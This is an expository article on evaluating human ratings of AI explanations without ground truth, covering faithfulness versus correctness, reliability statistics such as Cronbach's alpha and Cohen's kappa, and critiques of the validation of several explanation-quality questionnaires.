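# Measuring how good users find AI explanations when no ground truth is available

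## What a rating of an explanation can and cannot measure

Explainable AI research tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. An explanation may be a few sentences, a list of factors with weights, or an image with the influential parts highlighted. To find out whether explanations are any good, researchers and organisations often ask people to rate them. For example, a taxpayer asks the tax office why her refund is late, and an AI system replies that her return is in manual review because the income statement for March is missing. The message is short and plausible, and she gives it 6 out of 7. She cannot check the reason because she cannot see the case file. She also has no reference explanation, meaning one treated as correct, to compare it with. In *Selecting the Right LLM for eGov Explanations*, Limonad, Fournier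 and colleagues (2025) gave survey respondents a query much like hers, along with a reference explanation that the researchers had written.

Her rating of 6 measures perceived quality, meaning how good readers say an explanation is. It is harder to establish whether it measures anything more.

### Four things behind one score

Suppose that software at the tax office sends doubtful returns to manual review, and that the message to the taxpayer explains why it sent hers. Her rating of the message might reflect whether it is right about her case, for example whether the March statement is in fact missing. This is correctness about the task, and a clerk with the file could check it in a minute.

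The score might instead reflect faithfulness, which is whether the stated reason is the one that actually led the software to hold the return. A message can be faithful or true about the case without being both. For example, the statement may really be missing while the software reacted to a changed bank account, which makes the message true but unfaithful. If the taxpayer did send the statement and the software failed to read the scan, the message is faithful but false about the case. It is also the message she most needs, because it lets her get the mistake corrected. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that warns against confusing the two. Under that definition, a faithful explanation describes how the model decides, which is different from giving a sound argument for solving the task.

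Not everyone wants faithfulness in this sense. In a talk that Stumpf, Teso and Daly include in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defended explanations that show why a conclusion is valid, whether or not the system reached it that way. Such explanations seem reasonable for someone who wants to check a conclusion, but they are less helpful to someone who wants to know how the software will treat next year's tax return.

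Ease of reading can also raise a rating that was meant to measure whether an explanation is true. In a 2012 experiment cited in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), lay people who read easy scientific arguments were more convinced, and less aware of the limits of their own knowledge, than those who read difficult ones. The paper argues that explanation quality has several dimensions that can vary independently, so no single score captures them all.

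Finally, the taxpayer may be scoring her own understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats correctness as a property of the explanation and understanding as a state of the user. Stumpf and colleagues further separate perceived understanding, which a questionnaire can record, from actual understanding, which requires a test. In one such test, forward simulation, people use explanations to predict what the AI system will output. For example, the taxpayer might be asked to predict whether the software would also hold a return that lacked the June statement. Her 6 may only mean that she feels she could predict this. Baer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's perceived understanding often exceeded what they could demonstrate.

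Splitting the question into four would help only partly. If someone asks the taxpayer directly whether the reason is true, she will probably answer even though she still hasn't seen the file.

### Three situations that go by the name "no ground truth"

Ground truth is a verified correct answer or explanation that others can be scored against. People say it is missing in at least three different situations, and the remedies differ.

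In some cases nobody knows the correct explanation. This is usually true when judging faithfulness, because no one can simply read a large model's reasons off its internal computations. Researchers use indirect tests instead, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, which leaves it "an open validation problem". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) rules out human judgement of faithfulness altogether, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers do know the correct explanation for artificial systems whose decision rule they wrote themselves, though results from those systems may not carry over to others. Facts about the world can also be unavailable. In an example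 from Stumpf and colleagues, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, so no one can verify an explanation that rests on the expected default.

In other cases, such as the facts of the taxpayer's case, a correct explanation exists but is expensive to obtain. An office that sends 100,000 such messages cannot afford to have a clerk check each one against the file, but it can probably afford to have 200 checked. A rating study without even that small sample lacks information it could have had.

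In the third situation, competent people disagree about what would count as correct. Of two clerks reading the same file, one attributes the delay to the missing statement and the other to a staff shortage that has stretched manual review to nine weeks. Both facts are true, but the clerks disagree about which belongs in the explanation. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that many concepts in the evaluation of generative AI are similarly abstract and contested, with no universally agreed labels to check a measurement against. They recommend writing down an explicit definition before building the questionnaire, so that people can debate the two separately. Explanation research still has work to do on definitions. Timo Speith told the 2025 seminar that he had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications. Reviewing more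 files does not resolve this kind of disagreement, and averaging can hide it. If half the clerks score an explanation 2 and the other half 6, the mean is 4, a score that no clerk gave.

### When perceived quality is the target

A tax office can have good reasons to care about the ratings themselves, because people who find a message confusing may phone, complain, or give up on the online service. Limonad and colleagues link perceived quality to trust in e-government services and further use of them. Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2024) deliberately measured perceived rather than "objective" quality in *How well can a large language model explain business processes* for a similar reason. If the question is which of two messages taxpayers find clearer, their ratings can answer it without a separate ground truth.

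The rating becomes a proxy when someone uses it to support a different claim, such as that the explanations are correct or that they help people do something. What matters then depends on the purpose. Stumpf and colleagues want an auditor to have actual understanding and explanations that are true to the system's decisions, and they consider end-user satisfaction less relevant when the goal is to improve a model. In a potentially harmful case described by Jacovi and Goldberg, a judge receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the system's actual reasoning. If the explanation is unfaithful to that reasoning, being convincing makes it more harmful.

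Measuring usefulness instead of opinion still does not show whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights parts of a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept more of the correct answers and perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. Better performance shows that the explanations are useful, which may be all that a particular application needs.

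High ratings are weak evidence even that an explanation is useful. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* cites a 2021 finding of a trade-off between how highly people rated a system and how well they and the system performed together.

### Reliability and validity

The taxpayer's 6 is an answer to a Likert item, which is a statement such as "The explanation is clear" with a graded scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Questionnaires normally contain several items on each topic. *Statistics notes* (Bland and Altman, 1997) explains that some quantities, such as anxiety in medicine, cannot be measured directly, so researchers ask a series of questions and combine the answers into one number. The unobserved quality behind the answers, here clarity, is called the construct.

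Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are across items, raters or occasions, and validity is whether it captures the construct it is meant to measure at all. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) roughly equates reliability with precision in statistics and validity with the absence of bias.

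Evidence for validity comes in several forms. Imagine that the tax office wants a scale for the truthfulness of its messages.

- **Content validity** means that the items cover all the relevant aspects of the construct. Three items about grammar would fail at once.
- **Convergent validity** means that the scores agree with those from another, already validated measure of the same construct.
- **Discriminant validity** means that the scores stay apart from measures of other things. If truthfulness scores rise and fall with scores for politeness, the scale is probably picking up a general liking for the message.
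- **Criterion validity** means that the scores match or predict an accepted outside standard, such as a clerk's check against the file.

Construct validity is the broader question of whether the scores behave as scores of that construct should. Convergent and discriminant evidence bear on it directly. *Measurement and Fairness* notes that disciplines differ on whether content and criterion validity are also part of construct validity.

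Without a ground truth, the tax office cannot use the criterion it would most like to use. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) instead compares measures with one another, on the principle that measures of the same construct should correlate and measures of unrelated constructs should not. This is sensible, but it can fail when the measures share a flaw. Chehbouni and colleagues raise the same worry about validating automatic scoring by its correlation with human ratings, which may themselves be invalid.

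### Cronbach's alpha: do the items agree?

The usual statistic for consistency among items is Cronbach's alpha. In the form given by the CBU statistics Wiki's *A note on Cronbach's alpha*, with k as the number of items, it is

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of the total score)

Suppose a questionnaire has three items on clarity, and the answers to each item have a variance of 2 across readers (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The item variances then add up to 6. If the items were uncorrelated, the total score would also have a variance of 6, and alpha would be 3/2 × (1 − 6/6) = 0. If they were perfectly correlated, the total would have a variance of 18, and alpha would be 3/2 × (1 − 6/18) = 1. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of items, the total has a variance of 12, and alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 6/12) = 0.75. The CBU statistics Wiki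 cites a rule of thumb from Bland and Altman that treats 0.70 as satisfactory.

Alpha also depends on the length of the questionnaire. Six items with the same variances and correlations would give 6/5 × (1 − 12/42), or about 0.86, although no item is any better. Tavakol and Dennick (2011) warn about this effect in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* and add that a value above 0.90 may mean that some items repeat the same question in different words. The formula also assumes that all items have the same true-score variance. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* describes this assumption as rarely met in practice, so alpha can come out too high or too low.

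A reader who cannot check an explanation, such as the taxpayer, will likely rely on one general impression when asked whether the message is truthful, whether it is accurate and whether it gives the real reason. Alpha will be high, even though the scale may have measured only that impression.

### Cohen's kappa: do the raters agree?

Alpha concerns items. For agreement between two raters who sort the same cases into categories, the standard statistic is Cohen's kappa:

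kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal. Two of them agree that 6 traces are abnormal and 11 are normal, and disagree on the other 3, so observed agreement is 17/20, or 0.85. One obstetrician labels 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. If each assigned labels at random at those rates, their expected agreement would be 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.69.

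The correction for chance matters a good deal when readers accept most explanations. Two readers who each accept 90% of explanations at random will agree on 82% of them. That plain agreement rate would look respectable, but kappa would be zero.

### How raters can agree and all be wrong

Neither formula contains a term for whether the judgements are correct. Suppose two readers sort 20 explanations into true and false. Ten are true but clumsily written, and the other ten are false but read well. Both readers go by the writing, so they mark every false explanation as true and every true one as false. All 40 judgements are wrong, yet observed agreement is 1, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is 1, its maximum.

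The example is extreme, but the conditions behind it are common. Readers of the same message lack the same case file and respond to the same fluent prose, so they err in the same direction. Agreement among raters is evidence of truth only if they have some access to the truth and do not all share the same source of error.

Adding raters does not remove a bias they all share. Suppose an explanation deserves 3 out of 7 for truthfulness, good writing raises every reader's score by 2 points, and individual scores vary around the result with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 100 readers will be close to 5, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.8 to 5.2. With 10,000 readers, the interval narrows to between 4.98 and 5.02, but the average is still about 2 points too high.

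## The Explanation Satisfaction Scale and the scales that followed it

Many studies that ask people to rate AI explanations take their questions from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues introduced it in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), in connection with an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. They shortened it in a journal article, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023).

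The 2023 version has seven statements about an explanation, and users rate their agreement with each on a five-point scale after they have worked with the system. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they sufficiently understand the system or process. They warn in *Measures for explainable AI* that people may report being satisfied "when in fact their understanding is piecemeal or flawed". The taxpayer with the delayed refund could score high on the scale while holding a false belief about why the office stopped her return, because the scale is designed to measure how well she feels she understands, not whether she is right.

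### Nearly the same questions for two kinds of judge

The same team also wrote an Explanation Goodness Checklist of seven yes-or-no questions. Researchers or domain experts who did not build the system use it to judge the explanation apart from any particular user's situation. The table shows both sets of questions in shortened form.

| Subject | Satisfaction scale (users, 1 to 5) | Goodness checklist (independent researchers, yes or no) |
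|---|---|---|
| Understanding | I know how the tool works | Helps me understand how the tool works |
| Satisfaction | Is satisfying | Is satisfying |
| Detail | Has sufficient detail | Is sufficiently detailed |
| Completeness | Seems complete | Is sufficiently complete |
| Use | Tells me how to use the tool | Helps me know how to use the tool |
| Goals | Is useful to my goals | No counterpart |
| Accuracy of the tool | Shows me how accurate the tool is | Lets me know how accurate or reliable the tool is |
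| Trust | 2018 version only: lets me judge when to trust the tool and when not to | Lets me know how trustworthy the tool is |

Only users answer a question about their goals, presumably because an outsider wouldn't know them. Users say whether the explanation "seems" complete, while the independent judge says whether it is. A researcher who cannot inspect the system can judge completeness little better than the taxpayer can. The checklist also includes items on whether the explanation helps "me" understand and whether it is satisfying, so the judge is partly reporting a personal reaction.

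The accuracy item is about whether the explanation shows how accurate the tool is, for example by mentioning that the software is right in 90% of cases. Neither questionnaire has an item about whether the explanation itself is accurate, even though Hoffman (2019) put "veridicality or fidelity" first in a list of criteria for good explanations from the literature. This omission is easy to overlook. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) uses the seven items and describes them as assessing "perceived correctness", among other things.

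### What the 2018 validation consisted of

Researchers disagree about whether anyone has validated the satisfaction scale. Hoffman and colleagues concluded in their 2018 preprint that it is valid. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) write in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* that it was tested for content, construct and discriminant validity. Baer and colleagues, who adapted some of its items for their heatmap study, write that it is widely used but "has not been psychometrically validated". The preprint reports some validation work, but less than its own conclusion or the XEQ paper suggests.

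The team began with nine statements and showed them to 35 people at a DARPA meeting of explainable AI researchers. Three of the 35 identified themselves as psychologists. Each person marked every statement as essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The method comes from a 1975 paper by Lawshe, whose content validity ratio for an item is

CVR = (number of experts who rate the item essential − N/2) / (N/2)

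where N is the number of experts. The ratio is −1 if nobody considers the item essential, 0 if half of them do, and 1 if everyone does.

When Hoffman and colleagues calculated the content validity ratio, they counted "useful" answers together with "essential" ones, whereas Lawshe's formula counts only "essential" answers. If 14 of the 35 experts call an item essential, 14 call it useful and 7 call it unnecessary, Lawshe's formula gives (14 − 17.5)/17.5 = −0.2, which would normally count against keeping the item. Including the "useful" answers raises the result to (28 − 17.5)/17.5 = 0.6. Even with those answers included, the average was only 0.43 among people with doctorates and 0.60 among computer scientists. The preprint cites 0.50 as the critical value, but the team accepted the lower figures because its sample was relatively large. Later papers, such as *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), mention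 the content validity ratio without this detail, so a reader who knows Lawshe's formula will probably take it as stronger evidence than it is.

The team dropped the statement that the explanation "contains irrelevant details" after many of the experts found it confusing. It was the only statement on which agreement counted against the explanation, so a user who agrees with all eight remaining statements out of politeness or haste gives the explanation a perfect score.

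The preprint reports reliability as a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation between items of 0.71. These figures are inconsistent, because eight items with similar variances and an average correlation of 0.71 would have an alpha of about 0.95, while an alpha of 0.86 implies an average correlation of about 0.43. Hoffman and colleagues also don't state whose answers they analysed. The figures appear in their account of the expert review, so they may describe how consistently the 35 experts judged the importance of the items. If so, they don't show whether users answer the items consistently.

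The team's other test compared good explanations with bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones give directions, and the researchers wrote bad versions. Eight students and junior researchers at Hoffman's own institute rated explanations with the scale. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that was only marginally significant (p < 0.08). These numbers also seem to contain errors. The reported F statistic of 0.455 would give a p-value of about 0.5, so it is probably a misprint for 4.55. A mean of 42.75 is also impossible on eight five-point items, which add up to at most 40.

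A bigger problem is that the bad explanations had several kinds of flaw. Some were sparse, some contained irrelevant detail, and some were false. The bad text on cruise control wrongly claims that the device holds the engine's speed constant, but it also mentions a "bidirectional screw-drive electric motor", so readers may have marked it down for the jargon. The hurricane pair would have been a better test of whether readers' scores depend on truth, because the bad version is in plain language and about as long as the good one. It claims that the computer looks up the path that past hurricanes from the same starting point took most often, while the good version describes a mathematical model of the atmosphere. The preprint reports only the combined means, not the scores for this pair.

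### Which kinds of validity remain untested

Hoffman and colleagues call their comparison a test of discriminant validity, meaning that scores on the scale distinguish good explanations from poor ones. Psychologists often call this a known-groups test. Discriminant validity usually means that scores are distinct from measures of other things, such as trust, and the 2018 work did not test this. It also included no factor analysis, no comparison with an established measure of the same construct, no repeat measurement, and no outside criterion such as a test of actual understanding. "Not psychometrically validated" therefore seems a fair description by the usual standards, although the scale has some expert support for its content. In the 2023 article, the team describes its evaluations as "small-scale, targeted studies" and calls for more psychometric research.

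Discriminant validity may be a particular problem. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 participants rated explanations from a system that identifies fake reviews, using items for six constructs adapted from earlier research. Alpha ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, so the items within each construct were reasonably consistent. But satisfaction, trust, understandability and decision support overlapped strongly, which the paper attributes to a halo effect, where one overall impression influences every answer. The items were not exactly Hoffman's, but they cover many of the same topics.

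Results are also hard to pool across studies because the studies use different versions of the scale. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) use eight items on a five-point scale. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* uses seven items on a seven-point scale and credits them to a different framework. Baer and colleagues kept five items and analysed each separately.

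### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, proposed a ten-item alternative, mainly for medicine. It measures causability, which they define as how far an explanation gives a user causal understanding with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specific context. They modelled the format on the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke created in 1986 for rating user interfaces. Several items concern the interface more than the content of the explanation, such as whether users could change the level of detail and whether the explanations arrived in good time.

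One item, on whether the data included "all relevant known causal factors", comes closer to measuring correctness than anything in Hoffman's scale. A cardiologist could judge whether a heart disease prediction tool accounts for smoking and blood pressure, but the taxpayer doesn't know enough to make the same judgment about the software that reviews returns. Even the cardiologist's answer concerns what went into the tool, and an explanation could still be wrong about how the tool used it.

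The score is the sum of the ten ratings divided by 50. As an illustration, one doctor at the Ottawa Hospital gave a well-known heart-disease risk calculator 43 points, or 0.86. The paper reports no other data, and Holzinger and colleagues wrote that they were still working on an evaluation study. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) later added some evidence on content in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*. They translated the items, had their content assessed and interviewed end users about them.

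*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as an average causability score, but Holzinger and colleagues give 68 as the average for the earlier usability scale, which uses a different formula. The lowest possible usability score is 0, while ten ratings of 1 on the causability scale give 10/50, or 0.20. A usability score of 68 corresponds to an average answer of 3.72 out of 5, which would be 0.74 on the causability scale. People may also rate explanations differently from interfaces.

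### How the XEQ scale was built

Wijekoon and colleagues followed the standard steps of scale development much more closely. Their XEQ scale (short for XAI Experience Quality) covers a whole interaction instead of a single explanation. For example, a rejected loan applicant may first ask why, then what would help next time, and then how the bank calculated a particular risk score. The scale is meant to measure how well the interaction satisfies the user's need for explanation, along four dimensions:

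- **Learning** is how far the experience develops knowledge or competence.
- **Utility** is how much it contributes to completing a task.
- **Fulfilment** is how far it supports the user's goals in seeking explanations.
- **Engagement** is the quality of the interaction between user and system.

Most of XEQ's initial items came from the questionnaires already described. The team took eight from the satisfaction scale, seven from the goodness checklist, ten from the System Causability Scale and eight from a trust scale by Hoffman's group. It added seven new items on interaction, for a total of 40, then merged duplicates and reworded the rest, leaving 32. None of the older questionnaires has an item on whether an explanation is true, so it is unsurprising that XEQ has none either.

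Thirteen experts in explainable AI then rated each item's relevance and clarity. For each item, the team calculated the share of experts who found it relevant. The usual minimum is 0.78, but the team also kept four items that 10 of the 13 experts (0.77) found relevant. The 18 remaining items averaged 0.88, slightly below the recommended 0.90. Only four of the 18 were rated relevant by all 13 experts. "The experience was satisfying" was one of the four items at 0.77, which suggests that some experts doubted whether satisfaction belongs in a measure of explanation quality.

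In the pilot, 238 participants took the role of either a student using a chatbot that recommends courses or a welfare applicant dealing with an automated decision. The researchers designed a good and a poor version of each experience, and each participant assessed one version. Alpha was 0.96, above the 0.90 at which Tavakol and Dennick suspect that some items repeat one another. Thirty-five participants answered again four weeks later, and their total scores from the two rounds correlated at 0.76, so the scale appears fairly stable over time.

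The team then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that could account for the correlations among items. An exploratory analysis, which makes no assumption about which items belong together, found one dominant factor. In confirmatory analyses, which check a structure specified in advance against the data, all 18 items were acceptably related to a single general factor, and also to whichever of the four dimensions the team had assigned them to. Wijekoon and colleagues take this as support for both the general factor and the four dimensions. However, items that all reflect one general impression would also be acceptably related to their assigned dimensions, almost regardless of how anyone grouped them. The paper doesn't report a direct comparison of whether four dimensions fit the data better than one. For now, the total score seems better supported than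 the four separate scores.

The last step was a known-groups test, which the team, like Hoffman's, calls discriminant validity. The good versions averaged 71 points out of 90 and the poor versions 58. The size of this effect is somewhat uncertain. The paper reports a Cohen's d (the difference between the means in standard deviations) of 1.76. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a simple cut-off on the total score should then sort about 80% of participants into the right group, but the team's own classifier sorted only 63% correctly. The p-value of the team's t-test also implies a smaller d of about 0.8. That is still a large effect, and with 238 participants the result is much more convincing than the eight-person comparison from 2018.

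The poor versions offered less variety, matched the user's questions and knowledge less well, and did little to encourage interaction. The researchers did not deliberately make them less truthful, so a chatbot that gave varied, well-matched but false reasons for its recommendations might well have scored about as high as the good versions. The pilot also included no other questionnaire for comparison. The team explains that the closest candidate, the System Causability Scale, was already a source of items for XEQ.

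### A narrower scale for the features in an explanation

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, ask people only how well they understand a model's features, the pieces of information it uses. When a bank explains that it refused a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low, most people know what income is, but "character" could mean almost anything. Developers can use the scale before they train a model and then favour features that their users find understandable.

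The team interviewed six experts, held two focus groups with five laypeople in total, and collected comments on the wording from 89 more people. This reduced the draft to 28 items. In the main study, 1,440 participants each rated three of nine features from hiring, medicine and lending. The researchers used ratings from half of the participants to find the factor structure and ratings from the other half to check it. They kept eight items for numerical features and nine for categorical ones. Unlike Wijekoon's team, they also tested their two-factor structure against a single factor, and two factors fitted significantly better.

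The first factor covers what a feature means and how it is measured. The second covers its relation to the outcome, with items on whether the feature should be used, is important and is fair. The first draft had a group of items labelled "faithfulness", some about whether a feature belongs among the inputs. But these items measure what seems reasonable to the respondent, and the bank's model may rely on something else. Rossberg and colleagues state that they measure perceived understanding and do not assess whether a feature is actually causal.

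### Whether a high score goes with a correct explanation

None of these validation steps tested whether explanations with high scores are more often correct. The 2018 comparison included some false statements, but mixed them with other faults.

Vilone and Longo's questionnaire may come closest to being checked against known correct explanations. *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023) compared the distribution of the questionnaire's answers with a set of quantitative metrics, which provide a check beyond opinion but are not themselves known correct explanations.

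Researchers could fairly easily test whether users score true explanations higher than false ones. They could write pairs of explanations for a system whose decision rule they know, one true and one false, with the same length, vocabulary and level of detail. If users gave both versions about the same score, a high score would not be evidence that an explanation is true, though the scale could still be a good measure of how well people feel they understand.

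## The business-process study: building a 24-item scale

*How well can large language models explain business processes?* (Fahland, Fournier and colleagues, 2024) examines how people perceive a language model's explanations of business processes. A business process is a set of tasks that an organisation carries out in a certain order to reach a goal, such as deciding on a loan application. The team, from Eindhoven University of Technology and IBM Research, built a questionnaire that, unlike the earlier ones, asks readers whether an explanation is truthful.

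One of the team's examples concerns parking fines. When a car is blocking a crosswalk, the authority submits an extended fine and calls a tow truck, and someone asks why these cases take so long. The team's software can give GPT-4, the OpenAI model that writes the answer, up to three descriptions of the process:

- The **process view** lists which task follows which.
- The **causal view** lists which tasks depend on others for their timing.
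- The **feature-importance view** ranks the details that best predict the delay. In this example, filling out the hazardous circumstances has a weight of 0.9 and the region of the city only 0.1.

In the process view, the call for a tow truck follows the fine, so GPT-4 might conclude that the truck has to wait for the paperwork. The causal view shows that it doesn't. The team expected people to rate explanations more highly when GPT-4 had more of this information, and needed a scale to test that.

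### Choosing what to measure

The team kept the desirable properties from earlier lists that concern the content of an explanation. It left out satisfaction and usefulness because it did not consider them intrinsic to an explanation, which excludes much of what Hoffman's satisfaction scale covers. It merged some of the other properties, for example by treating parsimony as part of compactness. This left six dimensions in two groups. The team added trust and curiosity as background factors because both might affect the ratings regardless of an explanation's content.

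| Group | Dimension | Definition, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fidelity | Completeness | Describes all the information relevant to the condition explained |
| | Soundness | Is truthful about the condition explained |
| | Causability | Gives the reasons why the condition occurred |
| Perceived interpretability | Clarity | Is unambiguous |
| | Compactness | Is simple and compact |
| | Comprehensibility | Fits my understanding of the problem and how to react to it |
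| Background factors | Trust | Attitude toward the language model that affects reliance on its explanations |
| | Curiosity | General desire to know the reason for a condition |

"Fidelity" here means how correct the explanation is about the task, such as the parking fines. It differs from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes why GPT-4 wrote what it did.

Two of the definitions could cause problems. Causability requires an explanation to give reasons, but those reasons don't have to be true. Comprehensibility depends partly on whether the explanation fits what the reader already believes, so a clerk who wrongly thinks the tow truck waits for the paperwork might mark down an explanation that corrects him.

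The team also combines the dimensions of each group into a single score. Suppose one explanation gets 6 for completeness, 2 for soundness and 4 for causability, while another gets 2, 6 and 4. Both have a fidelity score of 4, although readers consider the first thorough but false and the second true but incomplete. Anyone using the scale to find false explanations therefore needs to check soundness separately.

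### Sorting 40 statements into eight categories

The team wrote five statements for each of the eight dimensions, 40 in total, and tested them by card sorting. In this method, judges see all the statements mixed together and put each one in the category it fits best. If several judges put a soundness statement under clarity, either the wording is poor or the two categories are too similar.

Each of the three rounds used five new judges. Between rounds, the team reworded statements that too few judges had placed correctly, 15 after the first round and 7 after the second. The team then kept the three statements per dimension that fitted best. The final questionnaire has 18 statements about the explanation, three about trust and three about curiosity. Limonad and colleagues give the wording of one: "The explanation encompasses all aspects and outcomes related to the condition."

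The main result of a card sort is the hit ratio, the share of placements that land in the intended category. Nahm, Rao and colleagues (2002), in *The Q-Sort Method*, illustrate it with three judges who sort 40 statements, ten for each of four constructs. Of the 120 placements, 102 are hits, an overall ratio of 0.85. One construct gets only 18 hits out of 30, and 8 of its 12 misses land in a single other category, which suggests that the statements do not separate the two constructs well. Nahm and colleagues note that there are no established guidelines for a good ratio. With eight categories, as in the business-process study, random sorting would give a ratio of about 0.13.

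Curiosity and trust both reached 0.96. Compactness (0.82), causability (0.81) and completeness (0.76) were also fairly high, followed by clarity (0.69) and soundness (0.68). Comprehensibility was much lower, at 0.47. Two judges picked at random agreed on where a comprehensibility statement belonged only about 30% of the time, compared with 91% for trust.

Curiosity and trust probably had the best results because judges could often recognise their statements from the subject of the sentence. Those statements are about the reader or the tool, while the statements for the other six dimensions all describe the explanation.

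The final ratios are also somewhat inflated, because the team used the same judges' placements to choose the best three statements per dimension and to calculate the ratios. With all five statements included, the ratio was 0.59 for soundness and 0.40 for comprehensibility. A new panel sorting only the final 24 statements would have given a fairer figure.

### A soundness statement that looked like trust

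A hit ratio doesn't show whether the misses are scattered or concentrated in one rival category. Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues (2019), in *Content Validation Guidelines*, describe a second index that does:

(correct placements − placements in the most popular wrong category) / number of judges

The index ranges from −1 to 1. For one of the three soundness statements, 60% of judges chose soundness and 33% chose trust, so the index is only 0.27. One comprehensibility statement scores −0.10, because 30% of judges put it under comprehensibility and 40% under clarity. The team kept that statement because its wording matched the definition of comprehensibility.

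The overlap between soundness and trust is the more serious problem for measuring perceived correctness. One of the trust statements reads "I find the LLM tool to be highly reliable and accurate consistently", and another is about relying on the tool for correct explanations. A reader who has just seen one explanation from an unfamiliar tool has little else to judge its accuracy by, so if she thinks the explanation is true, she will probably also agree that the tool is accurate. The team later adjusts fidelity ratings for trust, which is easier to justify if the two are separate.

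Even a perfect card sort would not show whether users score truth and clarity differently, because the judges compare the meanings of statements and do not rate any explanations. Judges may know that "true" and "clear" mean different things, but a taxpayer who can't check a message may still give it the same score for both. Colquitt and colleagues also point out that sorting methods like this one do not detect missing content, so they would not reveal an aspect of truthfulness that none of the statements covers.

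### The survey

The team recruited survey participants from among computer science graduate students at Eindhoven, IBM Research employees and members of a Reddit community. Forty-nine people, nearly half of them over 45, completed the questionnaire, and the analysis includes 47 of them.

The questions were about late pizza deliveries, slow processing of parking fines, and loan approval. In each of these three domains, GPT-4 wrote one explanation from a smaller set of inputs and another from a larger set. Two groups, of 24 and 23 people, each rated one of the two versions. Unlike the taxpayer, they could compare each explanation with a reference explanation, which the researchers had written and showed beside it.

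This design has two limitations that more respondents would not remove. The comparison rests on six texts, each from a single run of GPT-4. Another run with the same inputs might have produced a clearer or clumsier text, and therefore different ratings. The team also tested a different combination of inputs in each domain, so if the causal view works differently for parking fines and loans, the reason could be the domain or the other information in the prompt.

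The researchers checked the generated explanations against the ground truth before using them. That was sensible for a study of perceived quality, but it means the survey did not test whether soundness scores fall when an explanation is false.

### What the reliability figures show

Cronbach's alpha was 0.81 and 0.80 for the two main constructs, above the usual minimum of 0.70. But each construct has nine statements, and if the team calculated alpha over all nine, a value of 0.80 means the average correlation between statements is only about 0.31.

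A low correlation isn't necessarily a fault here. The paper describes fidelity and interpretability as formative constructs, whose dimensions jointly make them up but need not correlate. For example, a complete explanation can be false. For the same reason, a high alpha for the whole construct does little to support it.

Alpha is more informative within a dimension, where all three statements are supposed to measure the same thing. For compactness it was 0.49, which implies an average correlation of about 0.24 between the statements. People who agreed with one statement about compactness were only slightly more likely to agree with the others.

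The team also ran a factor analysis on each dimension separately. The reported figures are consistent with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers that captures as much of their variance as possible. A statement's loading is its correlation with that sum. The team set a minimum loading of 0.40, and all 24 statements met it.

However, that threshold is very hard to fail with only three statements. Even if the statements are unrelated, the first component captures at least a third of the variance, and a typical loading is about 0.58. The weakest compactness statement had a loading of 0.584. The team repeated its main analyses without this statement, found no significant change and kept it. The second-lowest loading, 0.606, was for the second soundness statement. If the numbering is the same as in the card sort, a third of the judges had put this statement under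 trust.

### Why separate analyses cannot show separate dimensions

An analysis of only the three clarity statements can show whether answers to them correlate. Testing whether they correlate more strongly with each other than with answers about soundness would require including the soundness statements.

Suppose readers form one overall impression of an explanation and answer all 18 statements from it, so that every pair of statements has a correlation of 0.6. The scale would then measure only that impression. But an analysis of the three clarity statements alone would still give a first component that captures (1 + 2 × 0.6)/3, or 73% of the variance, with loadings of about 0.86. The actual figures for clarity were 72%, with loadings between 0.84 and 0.86, which is what one would expect from either a good clarity scale or a general impression.

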